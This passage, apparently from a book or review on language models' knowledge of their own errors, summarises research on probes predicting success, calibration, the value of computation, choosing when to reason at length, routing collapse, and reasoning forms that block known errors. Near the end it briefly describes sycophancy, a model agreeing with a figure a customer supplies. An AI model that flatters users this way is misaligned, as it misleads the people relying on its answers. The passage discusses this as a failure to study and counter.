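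A self-model of error would have to record familiarity and knowledge separately. The firm's model may recognise a balloon mortgage at once, but that is no evidence that it can calculate the final payment.

### Comparing a model with its peers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would correctly answer items from a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's results.

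The tie between the two models is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Llama answered about 78% of the exam correctly and a predictor that always expected success would have done as well as either model. AUROC would have been a better measure for this comparison. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and without training, which makes their conclusion more credible.

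In another version, the predictors also saw Llama's and Qwen's finished answers. Qwen then judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, which helps when judging any model's answers.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge. They trained probes to predict the success of three models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, from each model's own activations and from the others'. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

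Suppose Qwen's activations contain a private sign that it has stored a certain fact. Llama has usually stored the facts that Qwen has, so that sign also predicts Llama's success. A probe on Qwen's activations could then predict Llama's success as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, even if each model has private information about itself.

To remove this overlap, the researchers kept the trained probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the models' own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set, but on mathematics they gave no advantage.

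The advantage on factual questions is small. On average, it closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In a wider comparison that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own activations predicted its trivia results with an AUROC of about 0.53, compared with about 0.50 for the best outside activations, a difference of 0.034. Even Gemma's own activations were therefore barely better than chance on these disputed questions.

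The test may also exaggerate the advantage. During training, an outside probe can learn to predict the other model's success from signs that the outside model will succeed. Those signs mislead the probe on the disputed questions, where the two models always have opposite results. But this can happen only if the outside model's activations contain some information about its own success, which is what the researchers were looking for.

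A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and mathematics is that whether a model has stored a fact depends on its particular training, while the structure of a maths problem is visible to any model that reads it. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. A shortage of data alone does not explain the lack of an advantage in mathematics, since each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 problems in the larger set.

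This doesn't contradict the finding of Lugoloobi and colleagues that a model's difficulties in mathematics differ from people's. Language models may struggle with much the same problems as one another, and those may differ from the ones students find hard.

Moran, Whiting and Yao looked for such a shared sense of difficulty in 19 commercial and open models. Their company, Pareto.ai, published the undated study, *LLM Metacognition*. They asked each model whether it thought it could answer questions about Wikipedia passages, without showing it the passages. They treated each yes or no as a cut-off on an underlying scale and analysed how the models' replies varied together. One common factor explained 55% of the variance. The models seemed to rank the questions in much the same way and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes.

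Moran, Whiting and Yao conclude that the replies probably don't reflect self-knowledge, because self-knowledge would be specific to each model. That doesn't follow if the models mostly succeed on the same questions, since accurate self-assessments would then be similar too. Removing the passages may also have made some questions unanswerable for every model, which alone would create a common factor. Their finding that a model's average confidence had no significant relation to its average accuracy is more telling, because it means the models that knew more did not reliably say yes more often.

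### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can make a model much better at predicting its own accuracy, but it may not give the model any general knowledge of its errors. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to predict their accuracy and then examined what the predictions depended on.

They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with 4 or 10 options, and had the models answer without a chain of thought. A model assigns a probability to every option, so the researchers could calculate its accuracy and output consistency exactly, without asking repeatedly. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Consistency is

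consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. If every option is equally likely, consistency is 0. If one option has all the probability, it is 1.

For each model, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights and a probe to predict the original model's accuracy on a question. With the extra weights in place, the model could make predictions but could no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to keep the original model for answering them. The advantage over Blandfort and Pawar's training is that the original model's behaviour doesn't change.

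The researchers tested the models on topics they had left out of training. In medicine, they trained on 18 subjects, including surgery and pharmacology, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. Afterwards, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. The correlation improved for every model on every set of questions. Some of the increase may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence, since the researchers had no comparable figure for an untrained probe.

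Whether the trained predictions tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about medical questions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. They were about right for questions the model reliably got right, but far too high for many that it reliably got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

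Yax and colleagues thought this might depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and on addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. In medicine, the training and test subjects were less alike. The researchers therefore tested every trained model on every set of questions. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy in arithmetic, but tracked consistency in medicine and the academic subjects.

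A comparison of individual questions gave a similar result. The researchers measured how far each test question was in meaning from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

The models' predictions also came to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later. In medicine and the academic subjects, they followed accuracy only for the questions the models had trained on.

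The last layer determines the probabilities of the answers, so a probe there might pick up consistency from the output. To check this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the layers. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and in arithmetic the predictions no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency. They still followed consistency, so that signal does not depend on the last layer.

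Yax and colleagues liken a prediction that tracks the model's consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on its own internal state. Tracking accuracy is, in their comparison, closer to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record. On that reading, the training produced something like a log of results for familiar kinds of question and a general signal for other kinds. The study covers only small models that answer directly, and a model that reasons at length may have no settled answer when it reads the question.

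### The same wrong answer every time

The distinction matters most when a model has learned something false. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the monthly rate equivalent to a loan's effective annual rate of 12%, which includes compound interest. The right answer is about 0.95%, because 0.95% a month compounds to about 12% over a year. The firm's model divides 12 by 12 and chooses 1%. If the firm asks it 100 times, it chooses 1% every time.

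The table compares this case with three others, using the formulas above for a question with four options.

| How the model's probability is divided | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All on the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Half on the right answer, half on one wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A quarter on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| All on the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

Consistency is the same in the first and last rows, so a prediction based only on consistency must give both questions the same chance of success. If that chance is 95%, the prediction will be nearly right about one question and almost completely wrong about the other. Under the firm's rule of using the calculator whenever confidence is below 80%, the model would answer the question about the monthly rate without it. Asking the model five times and taking the most common answer wouldn't help.

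Consistency can still be a good guide on average, because a model usually does worse on questions where its answers vary. But if it answers 100 questions consistently and gets 90 right, consistency can't identify the ten errors, which are where a self-model of error would be most useful.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may not be able to detect such errors on its own, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. This would also limit what it could correct by checking its work. Some evidence suggests that models can still catch some of these errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check its answers to trivia questions, and it rejected about a third of the wrong ones. The probabilities with which the model had produced the wrong answers didn't predict which of them it would reject (an AUROC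 of 0.48), but its stated confidence did (0.74). So a model can sometimes reject a wrong answer even when its probabilities gave no reason to. But it accepted the other two-thirds of its errors, and it rejected answers only after producing them, which is too late to help it choose an approach.

Grading examples is a more reliable remedy. If the firm grades a few dozen questions about effective rates, it will see that the model always divides by 12. It could train a predictor on those questions, which would be similar enough to new ones for its predictions to track the model's accuracy. It could also record the error in an entry triggered by the type of rate. The entry would be more useful because it would include what to do instead.

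### How far the training carries over

A developer can't grade examples of everything, so it matters how well a trained predictor works on new models and new questions. Kadavath and colleagues, and later Blandfort and Pawar, found only limited transfer to new tasks.

Xiao and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. In most of these experiments the predictor could see the finished answer, so the results concern judging answers more than predicting success beforehand. The shared predictor did better than versions trained on a single model's answers. This was true even for predicting Qwen3-8B's own success, where it had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The shared predictor had about eight times as many graded answers to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

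The shared predictor also worked on models it had not been trained on. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. When the predictor was given only the question, training on many models still raised its accuracy by about two percentage points. This fits the finding that models tend to do poorly in the same exam subjects.

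New kinds of question mainly worsened the shared predictor's calibration. After training on the exam, the shared predictor ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. Its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Rescaling its estimates with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

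For loan schedules, the firm could therefore start with a predictor trained on other models' results and rescale it using a few schedules that its own model has attempted. The firm would still need to test questions about effective rates separately. If the predictor rates the model's confident mistake as highly as its confident right answers, rescaling won't separate them.

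## Deciding how much to reason

Once the firm can estimate where its model will fail, it has to use those estimates to decide whether the model should answer each loan question straight away, reason at length first, or decline. Long reasoning usually makes a right answer more likely, but it takes time and money, and on some questions it doesn't help.

### The value of computation

In 1991, long before language models, Russell and Wefald proposed a general rule for such choices. A piece of reasoning is worth the improvement it can be expected to make to the system's decision, minus what it costs. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the formula in essentially this form:

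VOC(c, b) = E[ max U(a | b′) − max U(a | b) ] − cost(c)

Here c is a possible piece of reasoning, b is what the system believes before doing it, and b′ is what it will believe afterwards. U(a | b) is the payoff the system expects from an action a if it believes b, and "max" is the highest such payoff among the available actions. The system can't know b′ in advance, so E averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. The bracket is the expected gain from choosing with better information. The last term is the time, money or energy that c uses. The system should do the piece of reasoning with the highest value, or stop thinking and act if none has a positive value.

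Reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if it might change what the system does. If the model would give the same answer whatever its reasoning turned up, the bracketed expression is zero. Reasoning may raise the model's confidence, but it uses resources without improving the answer.

### A worked choice

Suppose the firm counts a right answer as worth 1, a wrong answer as −1 and declining as 0. A direct answer costs 0.02 and long reasoning costs 0.2. As with the programming contracts described earlier, an attempt with a chance of success p is worth 2p − 1, but here the cost comes off as well:

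value = 2p − 1 − cost

The table applies this to three invented questions.

| Question | Success rate, direct | Success rate, long | Value, direct | Value, long | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan with equal payments | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Answer directly |
| A loan whose payment changes partway through | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.40 | Reason at length |
| A loan with an unusual final payment | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.42 | −0.10 | Decline |

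On the first question, long reasoning would halve the model's errors, but the gain of 0.10 would be smaller than the extra penalty of 0.18. On the third, it would nearly double the success rate, but an attempt would still result in a net loss.

Now suppose the model overestimates both success rates on the third question by 0.2, putting them at 0.50 and 0.75. With these estimates, it values a direct answer at −0.02 and long reasoning at 0.30. It therefore reasons at length when it should have declined, and loses 0.10 on average.

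The same overconfidence does no harm on the second question. The model's estimates become 0.60 and 1.00, and long reasoning still leads by the same margin. An error that raises both estimates equally cancels out when the model compares them. Under this scoring, long reasoning beats a direct answer whenever it raises the success rate by more than 9 percentage points, whatever the two rates are. But declining always earns 0, so the error does not cancel out when the model compares answering with declining. The model should decline unless its chance of success is above 51% for a direct answer or above 60% for long reasoning.

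To choose between methods, a model needs to know only how much their error rates differ, but to decide whether to decline a task, it needs to know how high those rates are. A model that is overconfident to the same degree everywhere could still choose well between short and long reasoning, but it would attempt tasks it should decline. In practice, overconfidence may not be uniform. A model that gives itself a 95% chance of success on every task, however long it reasons, will always answer directly because it predicts no gain from reasoning.

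The table assumes that the model submits whatever answer its reasoning produces. The formula also lets it decline after reasoning, which can score higher. If the model could always tell at the end whether its answer to the third question was right, it would answer 55% of the time and decline the rest, scoring 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. No model can tell this reliably, but the web-search agents described earlier judged their finished work much more accurately than their work in progress. A system that is better at recognising its failed attempts needs to decline less often before it starts reasoning.

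### Why an average isn't enough for declining

A system that relies on its average success rate can misjudge when to decline, as well as which method to use. Suppose the firm's model, reasoning at length, succeeds on 90% of one kind of loan and 20% of another, and meets both equally often, for an average of 55%. With only this average to go on, its best policy would be to decline every loan and earn 0. If it can tell the two kinds apart, it earns 0.60 on each loan of the first kind and declines the second, for an average of 0.30 per loan.

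Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, derives a similar result for people deciding whether to rely on an AI system. In this economic model, the system has the answers at scattered points and estimates those in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. A user who can see where the gaps are benefits from the system even when it would be irrational to use it without that knowledge.

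The model also shows why an average can look too good. Gans compares the system's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, tasks are more likely to fall in wide gaps because wide gaps cover more ground. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as wide as the average gap. Doubling the number of points halves every gap but leaves that ratio unchanged. The result is theoretical and applies to a simplified, one-dimensional set of tasks, but it gives the firm a reason to measure error rates on the loans it actually receives, because a test set that covers every kind of loan equally could give a rate that is too low.

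### Rewarding reasoning that pays for itself

Few developers could draw up a table like the one above for every question, so researchers have tried to train the choice into models. De Sabbata and colleagues did this fairly directly in 2024. They scored each chain of thought with

reward = log P(right answer | question, chain) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × length

where P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and γ sets the price of each token. A chain that raises this probability from 10% to 80% scores 2.08 before the cost. One that raises it from 90% to 95% scores 0.05, so it would have to be very short to be worth writing.

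The researchers had two small Llama models write four chains for each question, kept the chains that scored above that question's average, and fine-tuned the models on them. They did this five times, with questions on science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. They compared this with STaR, an older method that trains on chains that lead to the right answer, regardless of length. The new reward cut chain length by 23% for one model and 32% for the other. Accuracy was slightly higher (50.1% compared with 47.4%, and 63.5% compared with 61.9%), but these differences are within the margins of error. The smaller model's chains were up to 50% shorter on questions it could have answered without reasoning than on the others.

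Computing the reward requires the right answer, so nobody can compute it for a new question. Training leaves the model with a habit of writing more on some questions than on others. The reward also only compares answering with a chain of reasoning to answering without one, so the model learns how the two methods differ but gets no reason to decline to answer.

### Sharing a budget among problems

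In the worked choice, long reasoning carried a fixed penalty of 0.2. When several problems share a limited token budget, the penalty depends on what else the model could do with the tokens. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tests of three mathematics problems each. The model sees all three at once but has to answer them in order, and its output stops after 1,024 tokens, or 512 in a stricter version.

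Before each solution, the model writes a label that predicts whether the solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth label means it will skip the problem. To teach it these labels, the researchers sampled several of its own solutions to each problem, set the length label from the number of tokens used, and applied the "skip" label to problems the model kept failing. They then trained it further on whole papers, giving it a point for a problem only if both the answer and the predicted length were right.

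The table shows average scores, out of 3, on papers that put harder problems first.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Same model, trained without cost labels | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Same model, trained with cost labels | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The trained model was good at keeping an early hard problem from using up the budget. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 1.15 when the easy problems came first and 1.12 when the hard ones came first. The untrained model's score dropped from 0.72 to 0.49.

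However, about two-thirds of the improvement at 512 tokens came without labels for how many tokens each problem takes, so much of it probably reflects learning to write briefly. The labels helped at 512 tokens, half the training budget, but made scores slightly worse at the full training budget of 1,024. A plausible reason is that a model can adjust to a new budget if it has learned how many tokens problems take, but not if it has only learned a habit of using a certain amount. The larger models had no training for this test, so their scores mainly show that general ability isn't enough.

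The label is also a doubtful measure of self-knowledge, because the model controls how much it writes. If it predicts 200 tokens, it can make the prediction true by stopping at 200. A wrong answer earns the same reward as a skipped problem, so skipping helps only by saving tokens for later problems. Because the firm loses money on wrong answers, it would need a reward that penalises them.

### Choosing a mode with the first token

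Some models can either write a chain of thought or answer directly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, trained such models to choose between the two with a single token at the start of the output. One kind of line break leads into a long chain of thought, and another closes the reasoning section at once.

The training signal is the model's own accuracy in each mode. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers in both modes, so that it would reliably follow the choice. Then they made it attempt about 1,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, 8 times in each mode, and adjusted only the probability of the first token. The score for choosing a mode is

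A = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the number of correct attempts at this problem in that mode, μ is the average number for the same mode across the other problems in the batch, and σ is their spread.

Suppose the model averages 4 correct answers in 8 attempts when it answers directly and 6 in 8 when it reasons. On a problem it solves 7 times in either mode, direct answering is 3 above its average and reasoning is only 1 above, so training favours the direct answer. On a problem it solves once directly and 5 times with reasoning, direct answering is 3 below its average and reasoning is only 1 below, so training favours reasoning.

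On a problem that matches both averages, the score favors neither mode, although reasoning would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. The score shows which problems benefit more than usual from reasoning, but not how large a benefit justifies the extra tokens. This may be one reason the models lost so much accuracy. Over three sets of competition problems, Qwen3-8B was right 78.6% of the time when it always reasoned and 43.4% when it never did. After training, it reasoned on 45% of the problems and was right 62.0% of the time, while using 23% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned.

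A useful baseline is a model that reasons on the same share of problems as the trained model but chooses them at random. Its accuracy would fall between the scores for never reasoning and always reasoning. The table compares this baseline, calculated from the published results, with the trained models' accuracy. MATH-500 is the easiest of the three problem sets, and the two AIME sets come from a hard American school competition.

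| Model and problems | Never reasons | Always reasons | Share reasoned after training | Expected from random choice | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 84.1% | 96.6% | 25% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 25.4% | 74.4% | 56% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 64.8% | 53% | 44.2% | 42.5% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, MATH-500 | 75.6% | 91.0% | 26% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
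| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2024 | 21.9% | 54.0% | 22% | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2025 | 15.2% | 43.8% | 23% | 21.9% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-8B reasoned about twice as often on the AIME problems as on MATH-500, so it could recognise the harder sets. Within AIME, though, its choices were no better than a coin flip. Exaone's choices were 4 to 5 points better than a coin flip on every set. Some of that gain could come from the preliminary fine-tuning, which may have improved the direct answers. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

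A developer can adjust the balance that training arrives at by having the model answer directly only when the probability of the direct mode exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues tried this on another small model, R1-1.5B, after the preliminary fine-tuning. With a threshold of 0.75, it answered 62 of the 500 MATH-500 problems directly and kept its overall accuracy, at 83.8% compared with 83.6%. With a threshold of 0.70, it answered 155 directly and its accuracy fell to 82.2%. The firm could choose its threshold in the same way, using schedules it has already graded.

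Kim and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 2% of the computing of AdaptThink, an earlier method that trains on the whole response. On two sets of problems with R1-1.5B, however, AdaptThink's reported accuracy averaged 56.5%, about the same as always reasoning, compared with 51.3% for Kim and colleagues' method. A model can therefore learn to skip some of its reasoning with little loss of accuracy, but apparently not with so little computing.

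### Routing collapse

A model trained to choose its own mode often ends up choosing the same one every time. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this routing collapse. Training reinforces the choices the model tries that earn reward, so a mode with a slight advantage gets chosen more often, which leads to more reinforcement and makes the model still more likely to choose it.

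Suppose that direct answers have a small average advantage, so each training step raises the odds of a direct answer by 10%. If the model starts at even odds, after 50 steps it will reason at length less than 1% of the time. Training of this kind usually compares several attempts at the same problem. With eight attempts, 93% of problems would now have no long attempt, so training would rarely produce evidence that reasoning helps. The model would then keep answering directly even on problems where reasoning at length works better.

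Kassenaar and colleagues ran into this in an early experiment with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their model could choose between a short and a long mode, but in every configuration it collapsed to one mode within 30 to 50 steps. The size of the bonus for short answers determined which one. The underlying cause was the task, because correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and writing more did not help the model solve the problems it failed. The difference between the two modes was close to zero on every problem, so the model had no basis for choosing between them. The labels had also become meaningless, since responses marked "short" were as long as those marked "long", at about 1,000 tokens.

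For their main experiment, the researchers moved to competition mathematics, where problems vary more, and gave a model with 1.5 billion weights three modes. They took several precautions against collapse:

- Answers in the briefest mode counted as wrong if they ran past 1,024 tokens, and answers in the middle mode if they ran past 3,000. The long mode had no cap, so it remained the only way to solve some problems.
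- For the first part of training, they forced some attempts at every problem into each mode.
- They raised the training score of right answers in modes that the model was neglecting, and lowered the score of wrong answers in modes it was overusing.

By the end of training, the model still used all three modes, choosing the briefest 20% of the time, the middle one 32% and the longest 47%. On MATH-500, it wrote 41% fewer tokens than the original model, and its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with the original's 79.6%. Models trained to use a single mode would have needed about 27% more tokens to match that 78.2%. On much easier school problems, the three-mode model wrote 76% fewer tokens than the original. The study covers only one small model, trained three times on one kind of problem.

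The third precaution pushes the model towards using each mode a third of the time, regardless of what the tasks need. If 90% of the firm's schedules needed long reasoning, it would steer the model away from the right choice. Kassenaar and colleagues phased the precaution out late in training, and the modes remained distinct.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, avoid collapse by starting half of all training attempts in each mode and then correcting for this mathematically. They also make the price of length depend on how often a reference model solves each problem. A correct answer that uses reasoning earns a bonus in proportion to

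exp(−0.9 × s × n / τ)

where s is the reference model's success rate on that problem, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and τ is the number the reference model usually needs. If the reference model always succeeds, cutting an answer from the usual length to half of it raises this factor from 0.41 to 0.64. If it succeeds one time in ten, the same cut raises the factor only from 0.91 to 0.96. The pressure to be brief thus falls mainly on problems where errors are rare.

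On AIME 2024, the trained model used 28% fewer tokens than the original and solved 56% of the problems at least once in three attempts, up from 46%. On an easier set, it used 78% more tokens and solved 86%, up from 79%. So the original model had been reasoning too little on some easy problems, and a rule of "less on easy, more on hard" would have made this worse. But it isn't clear that the reward caused these gains, because DeepScaleR-Preview, which was trained on the same problems without that reward, solved 58% of the AIME problems with fewer tokens.

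### Routing by probe

Collapse occurs because a model's choices determine what it learns from. A probe doesn't have this problem, since researchers fit it to graded attempts under every option, whichever option it would later choose. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose between five options: two models with 7 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-20B at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. For each new problem, their router picks the option with the highest

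p − λ × cost

where p is the chance of success that the option's own probe predicts, cost is the option's average cost in training, and λ sets how much the user cares about cost. Apart from the missing option to decline, this is the calculation in the worked choice.

On MATH, the source of MATH-500, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the high setting's 93.3% at 37% lower cost. On school problems, where every option did well, the router learned to use one of the small models, which was right 94.5% of the time for $0.34. The high setting was right 94.4% of the time for $2.40.

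These savings are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried a range of values for λ and the headline figures come from the best ones, but the firm would have to fix λ in advance. The main cost figures also count only the text that models write, even though every candidate model has to read the problem before its probe can make a prediction. The router did much worse than a perfect one wherever the probes were poor, and Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that better estimates of success would help more than a cleverer rule for choosing between models.

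Some of the saving comes from switching to a different model, so the results don't show how much a single model could save by adjusting its own effort. The three settings of GPT-OSS-20B come closest to showing this. As described earlier, the probes became less accurate as the setting rose, so the estimate is least reliable for the highest setting, which uses the most compute.

### Whether models already match effort to ability

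These methods all add something to a model, but a reasoning model without them still writes more on some problems than on others. This could reflect an estimate of how likely it is to succeed. If the value of computation determined how much it wrote, it would write most where reasoning changes the result most. It would write little on problems it can answer directly and on those it can't solve at all.

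Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it solved them reliably. It also wrote less as its success rate rose, and both patterns were stronger at higher reasoning settings. They conclude that output length depends more on how hard a problem is for humans than on how likely the model is to fail.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but incomplete. Problems that are hard for students are often hard for the model too, so the two patterns overlap. Length may also rise on failed problems because the model keeps searching for an answer. The researchers also measured success with the reasoning included, so where the model wrote a lot and was reliable, the writing may have made it reliable. A better test would compare success with and without long reasoning on each problem, then check whether the model writes more where the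 gap is larger.

Another approach is to change a model's assessment of itself and see whether its reasoning changes. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave models the same school mathematics problems with two different openings. One described the model as a mathematical expert, and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes. They trained a probe to distinguish the two openings using the model's activations, which gave them a direction they call self-assessed capability. They then added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model solved new problems without either opening.

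Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 25% with the direction subtracted, 38% with no change and 44% with it added. Adding the direction also made the model hedge less and correct itself less often. Li and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that such a state affects the quality of reasoning as well as its style.

But each condition had only 16 problems, so the accuracies correspond to 4, 6 and 7 right answers, and the differences could easily be chance. The effect also did not appear in the larger Qwen3-30B, which scored 88% with the direction subtracted and 81% with it added. The smaller model's 38% accuracy is oddly low for its size on school problems. The researchers mention that a 256-token limit spoiled an earlier run of the larger model, and the smaller model's answers averaged only about 150 words, so a similar limit may have cut them off.

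Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that self-assessment controls effort. Qwen3-14B wrote 158 words on average with the direction subtracted and 148 with it added, and the length of Qwen3-30B's answers hardly changed either. A different direction, derived from instructions to answer immediately or to take time, did affect length. Adding it to Qwen3-30B cut the output by 28%, and the model got 14 of 16 answers right instead of 13. The models seem to have an internal state that influences how much they write, but it comes from instructions about effort, not from an estimate of ability.

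The two openings themselves had a clearer effect on length. The four Qwen models wrote 24% to 48% more when told that they were experts than when told that they often make mistakes. This is surprising because an unreliable solver has more to gain from working carefully, so a system that used its error rate to set its effort would do the opposite. The models may have been imitating how an expert writes. A developer therefore can't assume that warning a model about its mistakes will make it reason for longer. Until models adjust their effort to their error rates, the developer would do better to measure the model's success at each reasoning setting and choose the setting for it.

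## Choosing a form of reasoning that blocks a known error

Longer reasoning doesn't help with every error. Suppose a borrower writes to the firm to ask whether the final balance on her loan is $4,210. If the firm's model tends to agree with figures that customers supply, a longer chain of thought may just produce more arguments for $4,210. The model would do better to calculate the balance before it sees her figure.

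This remedy has to come first because people and models can't ignore information at will. People who know how an event turned out, for example, can't accurately say what they would have predicted beforehand, a failure known as hindsight bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* cites research in which the bias persisted despite explicit instructions to overcome it. The problem is more literal for a language model, because each token it writes can depend on all the text before it. An instruction to ignore the $4,210 doesn't remove the figure from the prompt.

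The model's own first words become part of that text too, so a poor start can affect everything that follows.

### Forks in the road

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls "forks in the road", points where a model could continue in several reasonable ways and nothing in the text so far shows which to choose.

The researchers first built forks into a simple task. A typical problem is to find x, given n = 10, m = n + 12, l = n + 19, j = l + 17, x = j + 2 and a few more variables. The model can calculate either m or l from n, but only l leads to x. They fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions that always took the right branch but gave no reason for the choice.

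As training went on, the models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but their chance of solving it at least once in many attempts rose at first and then fell. They became very confident at the fork, even when they took the wrong branch, so further attempts tended to repeat the same mistake. When the training solutions worked backwards from x, which removes the fork, both models quickly became nearly perfect and stayed so. Adding a short reason for each choice of branch also prevented the decline. The original solutions had apparently taught the models to commit to a branch without teaching them how to choose it.

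The first word of a chain of thought can similarly affect the form of reasoning that follows. Researchers took small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on both text that went straight to the answer and text that backtracked to check earlier steps, and forced them to begin with particular words. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, much longer responses and better results in mathematics, while starting with "To" led the models to reason straight through.

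When left to choose how to reason, the models often chose badly. One set of questions asked for sums in unusual number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7. The answer is 12, meaning one seven and two ones, but a model that answers too quickly will give 9. The models usually worked through these sums without backtracking, and making them backtrack improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length, although they did better with short, direct reasoning.

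The researchers changed the first word and kept the question the same, so these experiments show that the first word affects the result. The link they found between the models' own choices and irrelevant features of the wording is only a correlation, although in the task with variables, rewording a problem without changing its meaning could change which branch a model took. The models were all small, with at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may choose better.

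A developer who knows that a model reasons too briefly about some kind of question could therefore set the model's opening words, or vary them between attempts. Nguyen and colleagues had models start with a random choice from their eight most likely first tokens. This recovered much of the lost chance of solving a problem at least once, and generally worked better than making every token more random. Varying the opening only helps if someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts, as a programmer can by running tests.

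### Matching the form to the error

Setting the first word affects how much a model checks its work, but many errors need a different change. For each of seven common errors, the table suggests a form of reasoning and lists what a self-model has to record before a system can use that form.

| Known error | Form of reasoning | What the self-model must know |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that shouldn't matter affects the answer | Withhold the fact | Which fact it is, which other details reveal it, and whether any part of the task needs it |
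| The standards shift to suit a favoured candidate | Write down the criteria and their weights before reading about any candidate | In which kinds of choice the standards shift |
| An option's place in the list affects the choice | Randomise the order, or read the list in more than one order | How close the options must be for order to matter |
| The model looks mainly for support for its first idea | Argue the opposite case before answering | How often the first idea is wrong on this kind of task |
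| Requirements get lost during a long task | Split the task and start each part afresh | The length at which errors become common, and what each part needs from the others |
| One kind of step often goes wrong | Hand the step to a tool | The error rate with and without the tool, including mistakes in setting it up |
| A slip occurs at a predictable point | Schedule a check at that point | Where the slip occurs, and whether the model can recognise it |

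Withholding a fact means the system doesn't have to detect or measure that fact's influence. Arguing the opposite case depends much more on the system's judgment, because it has to weigh the two cases fairly afterwards. If its first idea is right 95% of the time, there are far more right answers that a persuasive opposite case could overturn than wrong ones it could correct.

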